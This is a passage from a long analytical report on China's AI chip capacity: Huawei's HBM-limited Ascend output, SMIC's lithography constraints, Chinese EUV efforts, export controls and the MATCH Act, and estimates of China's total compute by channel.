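Counting only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's computing power this year. At half an H100 each, those chips amount to about 120,000 H100e, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. The headline estimate of about one twenty-fifth also includes Huawei's other 1.26 million chips, which bring its total to 880,000 H100e.

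The improvement by 2028 comes entirely from memory, as CXMT moves more wafers to HBM and wastes fewer of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM. Nvidia will be making nearly 100 million a year by then. Nvidia's newer chips do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, so each extra gigabyte adds less computing power for Huawei than it would for Nvidia.

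The figure of 9 depends on a chip that Nvidia has not finished. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, due to make up most of Nvidia's production in 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports put it at a terabyte, and Nvidia has since considered as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce worldwide. If each chip had a terabyte and ran at the same speed, Nvidia would get about a quarter as much compute per gigabyte and could make far fewer chips from its share of the world's HBM. Huawei's share would then be closer to 3% or 4% than to 1%.

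The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. An Ascend 950DT has slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's 2026 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total bandwidth will be 71 times that of Chinese chips with Chinese HBM this year and 32 times in 2028.

### CXMT's late start in HBM

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the memory from which HBM is assembled. Wang and colleagues expect it to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with only about 30,000 of them for HBM, so it has the wafers to make much more HBM.

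CXMT has good commercial reasons to limit its HBM production. A worldwide shortage has driven up the price of ordinary memory, and Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT's gross margin on its main business reached almost 85% in the first half of the year. Ordinary memory now earns more than HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, so moving wafers to HBM reduces CXMT's profit. The prospectus for its July share listing includes no HBM project. Wang and colleagues still expect the Chinese government to press CXMT to make more HBM. Partly for that reason, they forecast that it will use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

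*화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, an article in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, mentions a CXMT plan to move 20% of its 2026 DRAM capacity to HBM. That would be about 70,000 wafers a month, more than double the SemiAnalysis estimate. Even if CXMT reached that level by December, turning wafers into chips takes five months, so most of the benefit would come in 2027.

HBM is also difficult to make well, because a stack holds eight or twelve dies and one bad die or joint can spoil it. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT's production of HBM3, the generation used in Nvidia's H100, had slipped to the second half of 2026. By November CXMT had sent samples of the next generation, HBM3E, to several Chinese designers. Only about 20% to 30% of its HBM3E stacks work, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and in tests CXMT's samples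 performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. The leading foreign makers are already mass-producing the generation after HBM3E.

CXMT should begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year and expand it in 2027. It is also building a $2.5 billion HBM packaging plant in Shanghai. XMC is further behind. It has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line has produced anything. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is based on XMC supplying a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, so excluding XMC would lower the estimate only modestly.

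### Other Chinese designers

Huawei has to share CXMT's memory with Cambricon, Baidu, Biren, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and smaller designers such as MetaX. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. T-Head and Cambricon are already testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in commercial chips next year, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

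Cambricon is the strongest of these rivals, and its chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that J.P. Morgan expects Cambricon and Huawei together to make more than a million AI chips in China this year. It also describes fab capacity as a second bottleneck after HBM, a more pessimistic view of SMIC than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of the AI compute produced by Chinese firms. If so, China's total this year would be about 1.1 million H100e, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's.

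Chinese designers other than Huawei cannot add much to the national total while memory is the limit, because a memory stack that goes to Cambricon is one that Huawei can't use. Cambricon would raise the total only if it could do more with each stack than Huawei can. The other designers may matter more once CXMT has expanded memory production, because competition for customers could produce better chips and software.

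### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation. At its annual summit in September 2026, it moved the release of the Ascend 960DT up from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, the 970 in late 2028 and the 980 in 2029. In 2030 Huawei plans to begin stacking the logic dies of its AI chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding.

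The source of these gains is less clear. Huawei made the Ascend 950's logic dies smaller than the 910C's so that more of them would work. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which made about 2.9 million for Huawei through an intermediary despite US controls, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The 970 should be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Without improvements in chip design, Huawei would need about 3.3 times as much working silicon in each package (4 ÷ 1.2). It can use larger dies, which fail more often, or join more small ones, which makes packaging harder. Both options will use more wafers per chip and reduce SMIC's spare capacity.

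How far Huawei trails Nvidia depends on launch dates. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's today to 17.5 times as fast next year. The second figure compares Nvidia's new Rubin, which can perform 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, with Huawei's Ascend 950, at 2,000 trillion. If the Ascend 960DT launches in the first quarter of 2027 at twice the speed of the 950, Rubin will be about 9 times as fast as Huawei's best chip. Huawei would still be years behind, since Epoch AI does not expect any Ascend chip to approach Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 until the 970. The earlier launch would not ease the shortage of HBM either.

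#### Larger clusters

Huawei also plans clusters far larger than its 384-chip CloudMatrix. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Another, planned for late 2027, will have 15,488, and Huawei says it will soon be able to connect as many as 100,000 in a cluster.

In an Nvidia rack, or in CloudMatrix, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with the 8,192 chips in its SuperPoD. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the SuperPoD. Data for a neighbouring chip takes a short, fast route, while data for a distant chip passes through switches shared with many other chips, which may be congested. Huawei's advertised speed of about 1 terabyte a second in each direction is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Huawei has not published measurements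 of how quickly that data reaches the receiving chip.

The design suits some workloads better than others. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which have many specialised parts and use only a few for each token. An operator can spread the parts over thousands of chips, with only a few on each. The chips then exchange huge numbers of very short messages, 96% of them two bytes long according to Huawei, and the speed of any single connection matters less. With other workloads, a badly arranged program could send data back and forth across the slowest links and waste most of the added chips.

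Clustering chips also doesn't increase the number available. If Huawei put all of this year's 320,000 Ascend 950DTs into SuperPoDs of 8,192, it could fill 39. Clusters need more electricity for the same work, but China can supply electricity more easily than memory.

#### Opening up CANN

Better software would let Huawei get more from the chips it can make. Huawei has published the code for CANN, its AI chip software, and lists PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used tools for building and running models, among the projects CANN supports (Huawei, 2026). Epoch AI thinks CANN could catch up with Nvidia's CUDA, which improved for years because the leading AI companies kept finding its weak points and Nvidia fixed them. Chinese developers short of Nvidia chips now have a reason to help Huawei find and fix CANN's weak points. They also publish more about their models than most American companies do,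 which would help Huawei's engineers design for those models.

This process has only begun, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

### What satellites show at Horinger

Estimates of Chinese production rely heavily on leaks, analysts' models and company plans. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, offers a check because its buildings are visible from space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site now has 81,000 H100e and that its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts. Its capacity is about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have well over a million H100e, more than the combined capacity of all the chips Huawei will make this year.

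Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment on the buildings, calculated how much heat it could remove, and converted this into electrical power. Moving fans leave coloured streaks in satellite pictures, which helped Epoch AI tell when a building had started operating. The first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish summary of the research, the cooling on four buildings, one not yet in use, implied a capacity of 286 megawatts. This estimate was checked against the electrical substation, which could supply 304 megawatts, and the backup generators, which could supply 230.

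Satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks, so Epoch AI estimated them from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay in installation, at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The power estimate is therefore more reliable than the estimate of computing power. If the number of chips is right, one site has about a sixth of all the 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025.

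The planned expansion is slow. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to open this month, raising the total to 104,000 H100e, and a fifth to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. The fifth building reportedly has room for 100,000 Ascend 950s. A second Huawei campus, at Wuhu in eastern China, should reach about 151,000 H100e by December 2027.

Horinger alone is weak evidence of the national total, because Chinese companies could have spread their chips over many smaller sites. It does show how much computing power Huawei has gathered in one place, which matters for training the largest models. DeepSeek also wants a large site of its own. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a project of about a gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs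 there, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of Huawei's production in 2026 range from about 250,000 chips to 2 million. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) gives a median case and a deliberately high one. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relays a Bloomberg report on Huawei's own plan.

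| Source | Date | Chips in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| RCR Wireless | September 2025 | 600,000, Ascend 910C only | Huawei's reported plan |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 1 million | Upper end of public estimates, then growth |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 1.5 million | Each source of memory, added up |
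| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2 million | Twice the median |

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. Their totals differ widely because SemiAnalysis expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and gave little weight to chips without HBM, which it considered unsuitable for leading language models. Later in September 2025, Huawei published its plans for the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total. The 950PR is a chip for prefill, where low bandwidth does less harm. SemiAnalysis's lower count is still more useful to buyers who need fast decode.

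McGuire did not model memory. He started from the highest public figures for 2025 and assumed production would grow to 2 million chips in 2027 in his median case and 4 million in his high case. Without the stockpile, Huawei could reach those numbers only with many more chips like the 950PR, or with much more HBM than SemiAnalysis expects. Even in his high case, Huawei produces only 4% to 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly.

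Huawei's sales forecast suggests that 1.5 million chips might be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion. Spread across 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, while Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. The cheaper 950PR lowers the average, and Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres, as at Horinger, where they may bring in no sales revenue. The forecast also dates from spring, before the price rise. Even so, $12 billion would fit a smaller number of chips better.

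Some forecasts that look more favourable to China count all the chips its companies can use, including foreign ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects the computing power available to Chinese companies to rise from 4.6 million H100e now to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. These totals include imported, smuggled and rented chips. About 65% of the 2027 total would be American designs, leaving about 3.1 million H100e of other chips, mostly Chinese, built up over several years.

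Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 86% of China's AI chip market in 2030, when it expects the market to be worth $67 billion, according to press coverage quoted by Parekh in *AI*. Even if this is right, Chinese companies could remain badly short of computing power, because the 86% is a share of whatever is on sale in China. If Nvidia's best chips stay off that market, Chinese firms can win nearly all of it even if their own chips are weaker and scarcer.

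Epoch AI estimated Chinese production in 2030 under very optimistic assumptions. In its scenario, China's memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the highest forecast it cites, and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100e a year, at least half of what Nvidia is making now but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI also assumes that the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei has not published, will be eight times as fast as the 950.

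## Can China build the chipmaking machines it cannot buy?

Memory limits how many AI chips China can make this year. As memory output grows, SMIC's factories will become a more important limit, and they depend on imported machines. Chinese firms can already supply a good part of the equipment in a chip plant, but not the best lithography machines.

### Printing lines finer than the light allows

The lowest layers of a chip hold its transistors and the wiring between them, and lithography decides how closely a fab can pack them. Engineers measure the packing by pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

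pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k depends on how well the fab runs the rest of the process. The physical lower limit for k is 0.25, and 0.28 is a good result. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer (hence "immersion" DUV). Most EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33.

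DUV: 2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 80 nanometres

EUV: 2 × 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 23 nanometres

In production, fabs keep EUV lines somewhat further apart than that. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut up a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's best process, N+3, and found a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in the tightest wiring. An EUV machine could print lines that close together in one pass, but they are far too close for a single DUV exposure.

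SMIC makes fine lines by printing coarse ridges and multiplying them, a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The fab coats each ridge with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the ridge's two sides, and then removes the ridge, which leaves two lines in place of one. Repeating the process on the new lines gives four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC starts with ridges 128 nanometres apart and ends with lines every 32 nanometres when it forms the transistors' fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry current.

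Each time the fab multiplies the lines in a pattern, it adds rounds of coating and etching. It then needs further exposures to cut the parallel lines into circuit shapes, and each exposure must line up with the pattern beneath it. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* says such a layer takes at least four times the machine time. That probably overstates the load on the lithography machines, because multiplying the lines requires no extra exposures, but the wafer still spends longer in the factory.

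Extra steps also ruin chips. If 20 added steps each spoiled 1% of the chips, the fab would lose about 18% of them. Industry insiders reckon that about 40% of chips made this way work, against the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The Center for a New American Security estimated 26% for SMIC. Neither figure comes from SMIC, and yield varies with chip size. At 40%, Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month for this year's 1.5 million chips, instead of the 7,000 needed at 26%.

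### SMIC's best process and the next two

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into each square millimetre without using EUV. That is slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an old process that does use EUV. TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin, is about twice as dense as N+3.

Density also makes SMIC's process look better than it is. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work on 1 watt than the fastest core in Huawei's phone chip did on 4.5 watts, which is more than five times the work per watt. Some of the difference comes from Apple's better core design, but N+3 also needs more power than newer processes to reach the same speed. A large AI data centre has to buy that power and then remove it as heat.

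Analysts disagree about how much denser SMIC can make its chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Ahmad and Wagner think two more steps are possible. In the first, N+4, SMIC would squeeze the rows of transistors closer together and move at least one more wiring layer to quadruple patterning, reaching about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. In the second, N+5, it would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer and reach about 164 million. They consider each change plausible by itself but expect N+4 to be harder than N+3 was. These are their own projections, since SMIC has published no such roadmap. Epoch AI also expects an N+4 and an N+5, with TSMC's best process remaining about twice as dense throughout.

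SMIC could instead make more wafers at the density it has. China's leading chipmakers were producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of their most advanced chips in February, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). They aimed for 100,000 within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030. These are presumably monthly figures, the industry's usual unit. The February output is less than a third of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expected from SMIC alone this year, perhaps because Nikkei counted fewer processes. If Nikkei is right, the 7,000 wafers a month that Huawei may need are over a third of the country's supply, and SMIC has much less to spare than it would at 60,000.

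Other evidence points to a shortage. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design ability. SMIC has raised its prices, and in August The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* described it as the only Chinese foundry able to mass-produce 7-nanometre processors. SMIC added 8,000 wafers of monthly capacity in the second quarter, counting all its processes on 300-millimetre wafers. At that rate, it would need more than 15 years to add 500,000 by itself. Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, will also add capacity because the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to it, but as a newcomer it will need time and many lithography machines.

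### The Chinese EUV machine

An EUV machine fires a laser at tiny drops of tin, which turn into plasma and give off light at 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air both absorb that light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. Tin debris dirties the mirrors nearest the source.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It could generate EUV light but had "not yet produced working chips", according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the machine had not exposed a wafer and that more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme. According to earlier Chinese reports relayed by Asia Times, the Harbin Institute of Technology was responsible for the light source, an institute in Changchun for the optics, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's main lithography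 company, for the assembly. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the Reuters story as a product of Western anxiety and unnamed sources.

Later news has been about light sources, with no report of a chip. In October a start-up called Langdao showed a 15-watt source with 90% Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts it three to five years from commercial use and compares it loosely with Western sources of 2007 to 2012. ASML's production machines use several hundred watts, and a weaker source needs longer exposures, so it processes fewer wafers an hour. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November for a source that uses solid-state lasers instead of the industry's usual carbon dioxide lasers. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop light-sensitive coatings,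 according to iXBT.com's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Both tasks are useful to a chip industry but far easier than printing circuits continuously. After further Chinese announcements, Jo (2026) concluded in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that China was still far behind.

China wants working chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028, according to Overclock3D's *China sidesteps US ban with EUV chipmaking breakthrough*, while Epoch AI expects no Chinese EUV machines to be available to fabs until after 2030. Both could be right, since making one working chip is much easier than running a production line. ASML shipped its first research EUV machines in 2006, and chips printed with EUV didn't reach phones until 2019. At that pace, a 2025 prototype would enter production in 2038. China should be quicker because it knows which approach worked, but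 2028 looks too early for anything beyond a demonstration.

### Chinese toolmakers

China has done better with less demanding equipment. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. That is a share of new purchases, so Chinese tools must make up a smaller share of the machines already in the fabs. The estimate also gives little information about which steps the Chinese tools perform. NAURA, the largest of these companies, became known for its etching and thin-film deposition tools, which chipmakers use more often when they rely on multipatterning. This March it also introduced a machine for bonding chips together. SiCarrier, a state-backed Shenzhen company with close links to Huawei, is developing lithography, deposition and etching tools.

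CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography the most stubborn bottleneck. SMEE's strongest product is a machine for i-line light, a wavelength suited to older chips, and it has only 4% of that market worldwide. Since then, SMIC has tested an immersion DUV machine from the company Yuliangsheng, which is expected to enter use for 28-nanometre chips by 2027, according to PhoneArena's *SMIC is testing the first Chinese-built immersion lithograhy machine*. The government has merged Yuliangsheng's team with SMEE's into a single state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna. Production of Chinese immersion machines began in July, though only for limited commercial use, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*.

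A machine that prints 28-nanometre chips uses the same kind of light as the ones SMIC needs for N+3. But machines for N+3 must place one pattern on top of another more accurately, because the process uses several exposures where 28-nanometre chips need only one. A Chinese machine without that accuracy could still help SMIC make AI chips indirectly, by taking over older products and freeing ASML's machines for advanced ones.

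### What the controls bar and what they allow

China has meanwhile bought heavily from ASML. It accounted for about 15% of the company's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales this year.

The United States restricted exports of its chipmaking tools to China in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have since adopted only some of the same restrictions. The main categories of tools now stand roughly as follows.

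| Equipment | Main suppliers | Sales to China | Servicing machines already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Barred since 2019 | None in Chinese fabs |
| Newest immersion DUV | ASML | Restricted since 2023 | Allowed |
| Some older immersion DUV | ASML | Dutch licence needed since 2024 | Allowed |
| Advanced etching, deposition and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA (US) | Barred for advanced fabs | Barred |
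| Advanced etching and deposition | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Looser than the US rules | Allowed |
| Most chip-bonding tools | Besi (Netherlands), EV Group (Austria) | Allowed | Allowed |

Washington most dislikes what the last column shows. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to maintain tools in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, while their American competitors are not.

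The United States can't close these gaps easily because it doesn't make the machines. During Donald Trump's first term, a Chinese customer ordered an EUV machine that contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. The secretary of state had to persuade the Dutch prime minister to stop it, and the export licence lapsed. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a polemic by amuse on X against new legislation, cites this as proof that quiet pressure works. Washington has since extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, which gives it a legal argument for overruling an ally, though using the rule against the Dutch would be harder.

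### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, now before Congress, would bar sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill also names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, with all their subsidiaries, so officials could no longer decide case by case which affiliates to cover. In committee, lawmakers dropped a ban on tools for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep holes at very low temperatures.

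The bill would give allies time to adopt equivalent rules before the United States applied its own to their companies. The Senate text allows 150 days, plus a possible 90-day extension, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), and the House version allows 240. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the American rules could take effect between late May and late August 2027.

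The MATCH Act is now likely to become law. In early December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, together with the AI OVERWATCH Act and a bill on tracking chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but both chambers still have to vote on this one. Negotiators softened one provision, so that foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. The change would help ASML a lot if officials grant the licences, but not if they follow the policy of denial in the Senate text.

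The Dutch government has lobbied openly against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and his cabinet has written to Congress, Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports. Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML, which American chipmakers also depend on, as leverage. The European Union's trade commissioner told Washington that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*.

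Whether the bill would work depends more on its restrictions on servicing than on its restrictions on sales. Bernstein's analysts said in April that the original version could freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level and make existing tools almost impossible to maintain (reported in Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*). A ban on sales alone would make the plan for 500,000 more wafers very hard to carry out, but the 340 machines would keep running, and SMIC could still move machines from older products to AI chips.

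Opponents, including ASML's finance chief, answer that pressure speeds up development of the Chinese alternative, though he has sales to protect. The Hindustan Times adds that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, Aishengna could hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and study their data. That seems a real risk over several years. But copying a machine takes much longer than running out of spare parts, so in the short run a service ban would probably hurt SMIC more than it helped Aishengna.

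### Stacking logic in place of shrinking it

Huawei's plan for the years after 2028 relies on tools that are still on sale. Its LogicFolding technique splits a block of circuitry between two dies and bonds their copper pads face to face, so closely that signals pass between the dies as if through another layer of wiring. This fits more transistors into the same footprint. It also shortens signal paths, which allows higher speeds and saves power.

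Huawei is using its folded chip design in phones first. It reports that this year's folded Kirin chip has 54% higher transistor density than its predecessor, draws 41% less power and runs 13% faster. It plans to extend the design to AI chips in 2030 with the Ascend 990, and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031.

Phones are the easy case. A phone chip uses about 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds, and the heat from the inner die has to get out through its neighbour. Yield is worse still. When a fab bonds two whole wafers, it can't choose which dies meet, so both have to work. Epoch AI's example of a 70% yield for a phone-sized die gives

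0.70 × 0.70 = 49%

for the folded pair. The same density of defects leaves about 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's working, and

0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 12%.

Failed bonds would lower both figures. Huawei needs far fewer defects in SMIC's production by 2030, or a way to test large dies first and bond only the good ones.

Most of the tools for a two-layer stack are not covered by the export controls, and Chinese demand for them seems to be rising. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, rose from 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. YMTC already makes memory by bonding wafers together. But the controls cover some of the tools used to fill the vertical connections that a third layer needs, and Huawei probably can't reach its 2031 target with only two layers.

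LogicFolding can make up for some of SMIC's lack of density, but it can't replace lithography, because SMIC still has to print every layer. A two-layer chip uses twice the silicon for the same footprint, which means more work for the DUV machines that the MATCH Act would stop China buying. Huawei's density figure also isn't comparable with a foundry's, since it counts the transistors in all the layers over one patch of area. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by the same method, a 2026 AMD chip would reach 460 million transistors per square millimetre, against Huawei's 295 million in 2031. Nvidia plans to stack its own logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

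### Ten years behind, or closing fast?

People who say China is ten years behind are usually thinking of lithography, and they may be understating the gap there. If Langdao's light source resembles Western ones from 2007 to 2012, it is 14 to 19 years behind, though a light source is only one part of the machine.

China's estimated lag is shorter in chips than in chipmaking machines. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, puts SMIC about five years behind TSMC, based on when each first produced 7-nanometre chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's AI chips three to four years behind Nvidia's. Both estimates reflect what SMIC and Huawei achieved with machines bought abroad.

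Claims that the gap is closing fast usually rest on sales. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites observers who call the replacement of foreign chips irreversible and expect much larger breakthroughs within three years. SMIC's revenue did reach a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 91% of it from China. But Chinese customers would buy more at home in a worldwide shortage even if SMIC's technology had not improved. The rise in Bernstein's figure for domestic tools is better evidence of progress, but only for equipment other than lithography.

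Density is a fairer measure, and by that measure the gap is widening. SMIC's N+3 reached phones in late 2025 with about the density of TSMC's N6, which went into volume production in 2020, so SMIC was five years behind. If N+4 arrives with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, it will have about the density of TSMC's N5, also from 2020, which would put SMIC eight years behind.

Ahmad and Wagner also conclude that China isn't closing the gap. They add that Chinese chips could still matter strategically if they become good enough for running AI models, for networks and for security-sensitive work, none of which requires matching TSMC.

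## Where does China's AI computing power come from?

Chinese factories supply only part of the computing power that Chinese AI companies use. The rest comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, that the companies buy legally, get through smugglers or rent in data centres abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total from all four sources at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

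| Channel | Median (H100e) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, prospectuses |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Indictments, press investigations |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Leases, tenders, press reports |

Chips that companies buy or make openly show up in their accounts. Estimates of smuggled and rented chips have much wider ranges because they depend on a few known cases and a guess about how many others exist.

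The next day ChinaTalk published a sequel, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which Nick Corvino worked backwards from demand. He estimated that training China's models and running them for users takes at least 558,000 H100e. Many chips sit idle, in transit or in reserve, and he assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet is at work at any time:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The match between the two totals depends a good deal on the assumption of 20% utilisation. At 30% the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 15% it would be 3.7 million. The match is still somewhat reassuring because the two estimates were compared only after both were finished.

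### Chips bought legally

Before October 2022, Chinese customers bought roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. They then bought about 240,000 A800s and H800s in the year when those chips were legal. After that they bought 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the October 2023 rule. AMD sold them perhaps 35,000 chips.

An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models because of its high memory bandwidth. Counting H20s one for one with H100s would raise legal purchases to about 1.7 million H100e, more than any other channel.

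H20 sales stopped in April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence. It agreed to allow sales again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports. Something similar happened this year with the H200. US officials approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. But Beijing blocked H200s at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, so it is unclear how many arrived. Chinese companies have instead bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards this year, mostly for simpler work such as prefill.

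### Chips made by Chinese firms

ChinaTalk calculated the computing power each Chinese designer has supplied by multiplying the number of chips it has sold by their speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the total 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Alibaba's T-Head comes next with 470,000 chips, but they amount to only 70,500 H100e because each is about 15% as fast as an H100.

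Chip counts overstate how much computing power the smaller designers contribute. Financial Times figures, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put this year's Chinese supply at up to 3.5 million chips. Huawei makes 1.6 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and Alibaba and Baidu together make about 1 million. If Alibaba's and Baidu's chips are no faster than those they have already sold, they add only about 150,000 H100 equivalents.

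About 1 million of the 3.5 million come from factories overseas, which now need American permission to make most of them.

### Smuggled chips

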